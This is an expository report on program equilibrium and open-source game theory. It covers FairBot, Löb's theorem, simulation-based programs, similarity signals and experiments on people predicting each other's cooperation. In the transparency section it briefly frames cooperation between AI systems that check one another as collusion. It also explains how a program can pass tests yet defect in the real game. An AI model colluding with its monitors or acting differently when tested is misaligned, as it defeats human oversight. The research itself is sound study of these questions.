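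Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If your program always defects, I can't do better than submit one that also defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium.

The theorem also doesn't help players choose among the cooperative outcomes. Suppose I submit a program that enforces full cooperation by both of us, while you submit one that enforces the 60% arrangement in your favour. Each program detects that the other is different and punishes it, so we both get 0. Players can avoid this by agreeing on a program's text beforehand, but if they work separately they may never write the same one.

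### Cooperating if there is a proof

Instead of comparing texts, a program can work out what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and arithmetic can express facts about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. If everything that follows from the axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Adding a comment to the opponent's code doesn't change the outcome, since the comment doesn't affect what the opponent does.

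Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so they seem to be stuck, like Mintoff's two constrained maximizers, who each wait for the other to move first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take a system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and any statement P:

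**If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.**

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, even though that sentence only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. If the system could prove it when P is "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

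The proof of Löb's theorem relies on self-reference, as Howard's program does. Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". The argument then has four steps, all of which the system can carry out itself:

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove S, and can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
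2. By assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. But this is just what S states, so the system has now proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and by step 2, P is true. The system has proved P.

Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning relies only on the two programs' code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

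From a casual reading of the code, two FairBots could just as well defect against each other. They cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By the same argument, two programs that defect if they can prove the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, would defect against each other. Filan compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the designer has to choose the right outcome for the program to try to prove.

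Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. To get 3 from a FairBot, a program would have to defect while the FairBot cooperated, but a FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. The most a program can get against it is therefore 2.

As described so far, FairBot isn't quite a program, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs before concluding that none exists. Barasz and colleagues noted that versions with a limited search would work, and Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain number of characters still cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If the limits are too small for either program to find a proof, both defect. Duclaux and colleagues have put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, although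 some of their results still depend on an open question about proof length.

A variant by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell searches for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When the opponent is an exact copy, the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because both halves of the statement describe the output of the same code. This resembles Hofstadter's reason for cooperating, except that the program can prove that the two players are alike instead of assuming it.

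Like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. For this second proof, it adds the assumption that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Without that assumption, it could not prove that FairBot defects against the defector, because inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

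Oesterheld is less sure that unconditional cooperators can be safely exploited. A strategic opponent might randomly submit either an unconditional cooperator or a program that first simulates how I treat one. When I face an unconditional cooperator, I can't tell whether it is my real opponent or part of the second program's simulation, so if I defect, the second program may not cooperate with me.

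### Cooperating by simulation

Running the opponent's program is a more direct way to find out what it will do. Howard considered a fast program that always has time to simulate a slower opponent and then makes the same move. The slower program in effect faces Newcomb's problem and does best to cooperate. But if two programs of equal speed each begin by simulating the other, each simulated program starts a simulation of its own, and neither program ever produces an answer.

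Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that, with small probability ε, cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the input, and copies the result. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

When two such programs meet, each new level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The probability of getting past n levels is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the process stops with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the two real programs, which therefore both cooperate with probability 1.

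Whether this is an equilibrium depends on ε. Suppose my program cooperates with probability x when it faces yours. Your program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and I expect

3 × [ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

My payoff increases with x as long as ε is below 2/3, so I do best with x = 1, which gives me 2. At exactly 2/3 my payoff is 2 whatever I do, and above that I do better by defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a game whose payoffs are all 1 higher. If my program cooperates for certain instead of defecting, the chance that yours cooperates rises from ε to 1. The gap condition again requires this difference, 1 − ε, to be at least 1/3.

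A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but takes longer to run:

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Payoff of an unconditional defector | Payoff of the simulating program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

Filan points out that much of the computation is repetitive when ε is low. Oesterheld suggests that a program could first analyse the code of both programs, detect that they will only keep calling each other, and go directly to the result.

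The method doesn't carry over easily to three or more players. A program that simulates two others starts 2 × (1 − ε) runs on average, or 1.98 if ε is 0.01. Each of these starts about two more, so the simulations multiply and may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels of simulation in advance. Each program passes a shortened sequence to those it simulates, so they stop sooner. This shared randomness lets simulation support any outcome that gives every player more than their minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can't support some of the outcomes allowed by Tennenholtz's theorem without it.

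### How the designs compare

| | Exact copy | Proof (FairBot) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a version that has an added comment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most that an unconditional defector can get from it | 0 | 0 | 3ε |
| Its payoff against an unconditional cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing needed | One comparison of texts | A search through all proofs up to the limit | About 1/ε nested runs |

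FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program certainly will, either outright or by copying. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make the simulating program cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof again exists. Oesterheld shows that the variant by Critch and colleagues also cooperates with both. The simulating program fails PrudentBot's second test because it cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. If PrudentBot is changed to require only a high enough probability of defection in that test, all four designs cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium for ε up to 2/3. The exact-copy program defects against all of them.

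"Robust" has no agreed definition in this work. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference had found it strange that nobody had made robustness part of the equilibrium concept. The different uses of the term share the idea that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent is written. That idea doesn't settle some hard cases, such as how severely to treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

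The amount of computation required may matter more in practice. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often very inefficient, and Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Simulation can handle such an opponent because it requires a runnable copy of the program but no understanding of how it works.

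## How much must programs see of each other for cooperation to hold?

Few players outside a computer tournament can read all of each other's code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that work on program equilibrium assumes that each player has access to the other's strategy, nearly always without giving up any payoff to get it. A program might instead have to rely on a hint about its opponent, such as the result of a test that is sometimes wrong.

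### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose you and I submit the same program for the running game. Before acting, each copy receives a signal, either "same" or "different", and cooperates only if the signal is "same". If the programs are copies, the signal is wrongly "different" with probability f. If I have submitted some other program, your program's signal is "different" with probability d, so I escape detection with probability 1 − d.

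If neither of us deviates, each program cooperates with probability 1 − f, and each of us expects (1 − f)(b − c). If I submit an unconditional defector instead, your program still cooperates with probability 1 − d, and I expect (1 − d)b. No other deviation pays me more, because your program responds in the same way to all of them and cooperating would only cost me. The two copies are therefore in equilibrium if

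**(1 − f)(b − c) ≥ (1 − d)b.**

In the running game this becomes 2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − d). If the signal never wrongly flags a copy, it must detect at least a third of deviations. If it wrongly flags 10% of copies, it must detect at least 40% of deviations.

| Copies misjudged (f) | Lowest detection rate (d) | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
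| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.2 |

*Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) derives this condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, where d must be at least 1/5 + 4f/5. Each player chooses and commits to a "code of conduct", a rule for how everyone should respond to the signals.

Rearranging the inequality gives (d − f) × b ≥ (1 − f) × c, which is a version of the gap condition. By submitting the copy instead of a defector, I raise the probability that your program cooperates by d − f, and I lose c only when my program cooperates. Equivalently, in the running game, the signal must read "same" at least 1.5 times as often for a copy as for a deviant. Gauthier's constrained maximizers need the same ratio when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer. A test with many false alarms can meet this condition, but the programs will then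 seldom cooperate.

A much weaker signal is enough if the programs play more than once. Suppose f is 0 and the programs play T rounds, where T is at least 2. After reading "same", a program cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. After reading "different", it always defects. The most tempting deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The deviator gains 1 if undetected, but ends up with −1 instead of 2T if detected. In the running game, d therefore needs to be at least 1/(2T + 2), or about 4.5% for ten rounds.

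In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine (2016) apply the idea to games that people play through computer programs. They also let players send public messages when only some players receive informative signals, and find that in equilibrium the informed players report their signals truthfully.

### One number for how different two policies are

A signal could also have many values. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies games in which each player submits a policy that receives a single number for how different the two policies are, possibly with random noise added. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

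The paper's main example adds 1 to each of the running game's payoffs. Each player picks a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each policy.

If we both choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If I lower mine by x, the distance between us rises by x, so your policy cooperates less often. My policy also cooperates less often, both because the distance is larger and because its threshold is stricter.

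| My threshold (yours is 1) | You cooperate | I cooperate | My payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |

When your cooperation falls by one percentage point, mine falls by two. Lowering my threshold therefore doesn't benefit me as long as b is at least twice c. Raising it doesn't help either, because it makes us less alike and my policy already gets as much cooperation as it can. Any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if we both use it, and we then cooperate at a rate equal to that threshold. Always defecting is an equilibrium too.

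The amount of noise makes no difference here, because if it doubles, the players can double their thresholds and get the same results. But the players can cooperate fully only if the noise has an upper limit. If it follows a bell curve, any finite threshold will sometimes make a policy defect against its own copy, and a policy that cooperates whatever number it receives is easy to exploit. With b = 2 and noise of this kind, two copies cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

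The paper also considers players who can sometimes force the number to zero. If this works with probability m, an unconditional defector in the running game gets 3m from a policy that cooperates with its copies. Full cooperation can therefore survive only if m is at most 2/3, so the policy must again catch at least a third of defectors.

### Which outcomes can one number support?

In principle, programs that see only a single number measuring how much they differ can sustain the same outcomes as programs that see each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that for any outcome that gives every player at least their guaranteed minimum, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem covers the same outcomes for fully visible programs, and players who deviate face the same punishment in both cases. The measure needs only two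 values, 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise.

Under the theorem, the designer can choose the measure, and some of the allowed choices hardly measure difference at all. If the intended outcome is that I always cooperate and you cooperate two-thirds of the time, the measure must give our two different policies a difference of 0, and it may give two copies of my policy a difference of 1.

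A second theorem excludes such measures. It covers symmetric games in which each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the running game, and policies that use a threshold. It places three conditions on the measure:

- It treats the two players and their policies symmetrically.
- No policy looks closer to a given policy than that policy's own copy does.
- A player can always look as different as possible while playing any act they like, so a high number reveals nothing about what they will do.

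Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they must therefore cooperate equally often. The proof relies mainly on the idea that a player who was getting less could usually do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The result makes it much easier to choose among program equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee that the players cooperate often.

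### Can policies learn to use the number?

To test whether learning agents would find these equilibria, the paper uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. It also makes the Prisoner's Dilemma harder to play by making each act a function that turns ten numbers into three. A player cooperates more the closer their function comes to a particular target. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully.

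The two networks took turns adjusting themselves to earn a higher payoff against the other's current policy. Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperation is hard to start because a network benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if the other policy already responds to similarity, and a random network doesn't do so in any useful way.

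A short pretraining stage made a large difference. Before the networks met, each learned to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. In all 28 runs, this produced a policy that cooperated when the number was low and moved towards defection as it rose. The networks then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. Their average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, which is consistent with the theorem about equal payoffs.

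These results show that cooperative equilibria can survive further self-interested learning, but the pretraining came close to teaching cooperation directly. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then somewhat less as they kept learning. Learning to tell copies from random networks may also be poor preparation for a competent opponent that would defect. A different method, in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect the other's learning, sometimes found cooperation without pretraining. But its results varied with the random starting point, and even its most reliable settings left payoffs at about −4.3.

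### Giving a program a belief instead of the code

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial information more generally. In their games, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability for each program the opponent might be. A *transparency map* determines this belief from the program the opponent actually submitted. If the map always assigns probability 1 to the right program, the game is an ordinary program game. If the map gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the players are in effect back in the original game.

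A program written for known opponents needs a rule for acting on a belief about which opponent it faces. Duclaux and colleagues use a *caution level*, α. The program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least α.

Suppose a FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, has a caution level of 0.8. The map gives it a 70% probability that its opponent is another FairBot, 20% that it is an unconditional cooperator and 10% that it is an unconditional defector. The FairBot would cooperate with the first two, and their combined probability of 90% is above 80%, so it cooperates. If the probabilities were 50%, 10% and 40%, the total would be 60% and it would defect. With full transparency no program can exploit a FairBot, but here a defector can if the map makes it look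 enough like a cooperator.

### When nobody can see a deviation

Some maps reveal a lot about a program but still can't support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if the player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent's program learns about it. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive and any act, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and plays that act on receiving that belief.

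If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes possible in program equilibrium are the Nash equilibria of the original game, provided that nobody randomises. The proof for the running game is short:

1. Suppose that both programs cooperate in some equilibrium.
2. I can replace my program with one that looks the same to yours but defects on receiving the belief that mine now receives.
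3. Your program gets the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
4. My new program also gets the same input as my old one, because you haven't changed yours, so it defects.
5. I now get 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The same replacement rules out an equilibrium in which only one player cooperates, since that player could get 0 instead of −1. That leaves only mutual defection, which is always an equilibrium.

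Cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetected. That player must defect in any equilibrium, and the other player will then not cooperate either, because a program that always defects would get them at least 0 instead of the −1 from cooperating.

For example, you might test my program without seeing its code. If you know only how it behaves on a fixed set of test inputs, I can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the real game. Testing can deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

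### An experiment with eight programs

The theorem identifies cases where cooperation is impossible, but not how much information is enough for it. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question with eight programs and the running game's payoffs. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation would be collusion.

| Program | What it does when it knows its opponent |
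|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
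| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will (a FairBot with a limited search) |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will |

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 61% of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They may use CooperateBot with probability up to 2/3, because at 2/3 a defector gets 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as a cooperator. If DupocBot makes up the remaining third, a defector is detected a third of the time, which is the lowest detection rate that can sustain cooperation when there are no false alarms.

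To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues built maps that give most weight to programs close to the real one. They measured closeness in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight opponents two programs would treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the length of the longer program.

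They then varied how sharply the belief concentrates on the nearest programs. The *transparency level*, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

All the programs in a game shared the same caution level. At a caution level of 0.8 and with the behavioural measure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and it remained at every higher level. The other caution levels had similar thresholds:

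| Caution level | Lowest t for full cooperation, behavioural | Lowest t for full cooperation, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency because they must be surer of their opponent before they cooperate, and at a caution level of 1 they must be certain.

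The abruptness comes partly from the design. As t rises, the beliefs change gradually, but a program switches from defecting to cooperating as soon as the total probability reaches its caution level. With the noisy thresholds in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, players can instead cooperate at any rate from 0 to 100%.

When t was above zero, every deviation in this experiment was detectable, since each of the eight programs produced a different belief. Cooperation still failed at low transparency, because a difference in beliefs matters only if it is large enough to change what the other program does.

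### Which equilibrium does a population reach?

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so players could keep defecting. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows if it earns more than the average. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together.

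DupocBots can spread among unconditional defectors for the same reason that Robson's mutants with a secret handshake can, but no later program can exploit DupocBots by faking a signal.

With partial transparency, populations reached full cooperation in every simulation at or above the threshold. Below it, they ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of t with the behavioural measure, where the mix of programs kept cycling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

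Levine and Pesendorfer's *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (1999) reaches a similar result with a different process. Players usually switch to the best strategy already in use, sometimes copy someone at random, and only very rarely try something new. A strategy wins in the long run if it does better than each rival whenever the two compete and most players use it. Full cooperation wins when players can identify each other's strategies perfectly, but the ordinary Nash equilibrium wins when their information is poor enough.

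This is a stricter test than equilibrium. In a population split evenly between unconditional defectors and programs that cooperate when the noisy signal reads "same", the conditional cooperators average [2(1 − f) − (1 − d)]/2 in the running game and the defectors average 3(1 − d)/2. For the conditional cooperators to do at least as well, the signal must read "same" at least twice as often for copies as for defectors, whereas equilibrium requires only 1.5 times as often. Without false alarms, this means d must be at least 1/2. If d is between 1/3 and 1/2, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the defectors in this population earn more and so spread by imitation.

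### How far does the result depend on the programs?

Eight programs are a tiny sample of all possible programs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets of seven, ten and twelve, but only for full transparency. The same three groups of outcomes appeared each time. Every population reached full cooperation with the sets of seven and twelve, and 97.5% did with the set of ten. That set includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. A defector earns 3 against this program and a DupocBot earns 0, so in some populations DupocBot becomes too rare to recover quickly. These checks don't show whether the thresholds for partial transparency would stay the same with other programs.

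The single threshold also depends on an open question in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot would defect against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot must therefore prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation would fail. It could do this by proving that no proof up to a certain length derives a contradiction from the axioms, but nobody knows whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's search limit. The same question arises when DupocBot meets EBot.

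Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proof is too long for DupocBot to find, so DupocBot defects against both programs. If the proof is short enough, DupocBot cooperates with them. Under that assumption, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation with full transparency. With partial transparency, programs still cooperate when t is high, but at the higher caution levels full cooperation is also possible in separate ranges of low t. Raising transparency can then remove a cooperative equilibrium that returns when t rises further.

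### What does the signal have to reveal?

The detection rate d in the first inequality depends on which deviation a player chooses. A test may catch 99% of random changes to a program and still miss one that makes the program defect at the right moment. A player who wants to defect will look for the change that is hardest to notice, so cooperation is safe only if the signal detects every profitable deviation often enough.

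A signal that reveals more information can therefore support less cooperation. Suppose there are eight programs: a conditional cooperator and an unconditional defector in each of four programming languages. A signal that reveals only the language removes 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, so t is 0.67. But each player can switch from the cooperator to the defector in the same language without changing the signal, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A signal that reveals only whether a program is a conditional cooperator removes 1 bit, so t is 0.33. If the conditional cooperators respond to this signal, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

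The experiment with eight programs also shows that equal amounts of information can have different effects. At a caution level of 0.6, a syntactic signal supports full cooperation at a lower t than a behavioural one, but at 0.8 the order reverses. A signal's effect depends on which programs it confuses as well as how often it confuses them.

A visible label reveals nothing useful about a player's policy if the player chooses the two separately. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives an example in which each player submits a policy and a tag from 1 to 100, and each policy sees the other player's tag. A player can switch to defecting without changing its tag, so both players always defect in every Nash equilibrium. Tags have still sustained some cooperation in simulations of evolving populations, because a new group of cooperators may form around a different tag while defectors take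 over the old one.

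## Do people read each other well enough, and do they reason this way?

People can't submit readable code, so they have to predict a stranger's next move from talk, faces and manner. Robert Frank's theory that feelings such as guilt are visible to others requires these cues to be enough to tell cooperators from defectors. For cooperation to be worthwhile in the game used throughout this report, other people must cooperate with cooperators at least 33 percentage points more often than with defectors.

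### Half an hour of conversation

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked in groups of three for half an hour. They knew that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Each student then chose a move against each of the other two and predicted what each would do.

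Players who expect to meet again on campus have a reason to cooperate that isn't in the payoff table. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, a companion paper by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, describes how they dealt with this by adding a random amount to each player's total payment, so that nobody could work out from the money what anyone else had done.

The students cooperated 73.7% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time and their predictions of defection 56.8% of the time, while guessing at random would have given 73.7% and 26.3%. With 198 predictions, those rates imply the following counts:

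| | Partner predicted cooperation | Partner predicted defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 130 | 16 |
| Defected | 31 | 21 |

Overall, 76% of the predictions were right, which is hardly better than predicting "cooperate" every time. Partners expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors, and this 29-point gap is more informative than the overall accuracy.

That is just short of what the running game requires. If everyone cooperated with exactly those they expected to cooperate, cooperators would average 3 × 0.890 − 1 = 1.67 and defectors 3 × 0.596 = 1.79. Gauthier's constrained maximizers would come even closer to matching defectors, because they don't give up 1 by cooperating when they take someone for a defector. Even if nearly everyone were a constrained maximizer, they would have to be taken for cooperators 1.5 times as often as defectors are, and here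 the ratio was 1.49. But the students were playing for smaller gains. Cooperating cost them $1 and gave the other player $2, so they needed a gap of 50 points between the two rates.

### Six studies together

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments of this kind and combined the results with those from Frank's experiment and two others, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues. In all six, participants talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would play the game afterwards.

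The paper measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the same odds when the partner defects. Guessing at chance would give a ratio of 1. The counts above give (130 × 21)/(31 × 16), or about 5.5.

An odds ratio sets only an upper limit on the gap. For a given ratio, the gap is largest when guessers are equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, and it then equals (√ratio − 1)/(√ratio + 1). A gap of 1/3 therefore requires a ratio of at least 4.

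| Data | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 | None |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 | 0.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 | 0.33 |
| Brosig | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 | 0.23 |
| All six studies | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 | 0.19 |

So strangers do better than chance, but on average not well enough for the running game. Even the upper end of the combined interval is a gap of only 0.31. But the results varied a good deal between studies, so people may read each other much better in some settings than the average suggests. Study 3 reached the threshold, but its participants learned what the others had chosen, so it was the least like a one-shot game. Study 1, which found no effect, had the largest groups, with up to four people sharing 25 minutes.

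Sparks and colleagues left out anyone who had promised to defect. In every known case the partner believed such a promise and predicted correctly, so including these people would have raised the accuracy estimates. Some participants in their own studies already knew each other, which could also have raised the estimates, but it isn't clear that it did. Brosig's few acquainted participants were right every time, while those in study 1 were right 70% of the time, slightly below the chance rate of 74.5%.

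### What gives people away?

Frank's theory is about character, which should show even when nobody has mentioned a game. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes before telling them about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so nobody had a reason to put on an act during the chat. Two-thirds of the choices were cooperative. Students earned a dollar for each correct guess about what a partner would choose, but they could not tell who would defect on them.

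Other people watched the conversations on video. Viewers who knew what they would have to predict did no better than chance. Those who didn't know came closer to beating chance, but their accuracy was statistically significant only for people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues also checked four gestures that David DeSteno and colleagues had linked to stinginess in a similar game: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of these gestures predicted who defected or whom the viewers suspected.

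Frank's students may therefore have been mostly judging what people said about the game. Manson and colleagues note that once players can discuss their intentions, the task is to detect liars, which is a different skill. But I don't think one null result settles the matter. DeSteno's group found that even when no game had been announced, strangers who talked face to face predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online.

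The problem of mimics gives some reason to expect that people read each other poorly in dilemmas, since visible signs of what someone will do should last in coordination games but not in dilemmas. *Can we see inside?* (Vogt, Efferson and Fehr, 2013) tested this with one-minute videos of people who then played games. Sparks and colleagues list it among the studies where predictions were less accurate than after a face-to-face meeting.

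People can also predict each other's choices without any visible sign of character. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher point to conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to. If Ann and Bob are both conditional cooperators, and a friendly talk leads each to expect cooperation, both will cooperate and both will have predicted correctly, without reading anything in the other's face. Fehr and Fischbacher also found that selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, even though everyone predicted better than chance. This is the expected result when the gap is below the threshold, and it means that selection would favour the selfish.

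Slepian and Ames (2016) found another way that people can predict each other. Across 900 observations, judgments based on people's faces predicted whether they would behave in a trustworthy way. The reason seems to be that people know how others tend to see them and act accordingly, so someone with an honest face gets used to being trusted and behaves honestly. But that face looks the same when its owner decides to cheat, so it gives them no reason to think that others would have predicted the defection.

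### When the other player's move is known

Even people who can't read each other might cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment on this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Students played a series of one-shot games on a computer, with a different opponent each time. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 75 points each and two defectors 30 each, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25. Sometimes the students learned their opponent's move before choosing their own.

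| What the student knew | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

The last figure, 37%, is odd because an opponent whose move is unknown has either cooperated or defected, so one would expect a rate between 3% and 16%. At least 18% of the choices (37 − 16 − 3) must reflect a willingness to cooperate only while the move is unknown. This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* explains that, under this principle, someone who would prefer x if an event happened, and also if it didn't, should prefer x without knowing whether it happened.

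An evidential reasoner would produce this pattern. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 25 + 50 × P(C | C) and defecting is worth 30 + 55 × P(C | D). If defectors meet a cooperator 30% of the time, cooperators need to meet one only 43% of the time to do as well, a gap of 13 percentage points. Once the student knows the other player's move, the gap is zero and defecting is better. The essay *Interlude for Behavioral Economics* calls the result "a pretty resounding victory" for a folk version of superrationality.

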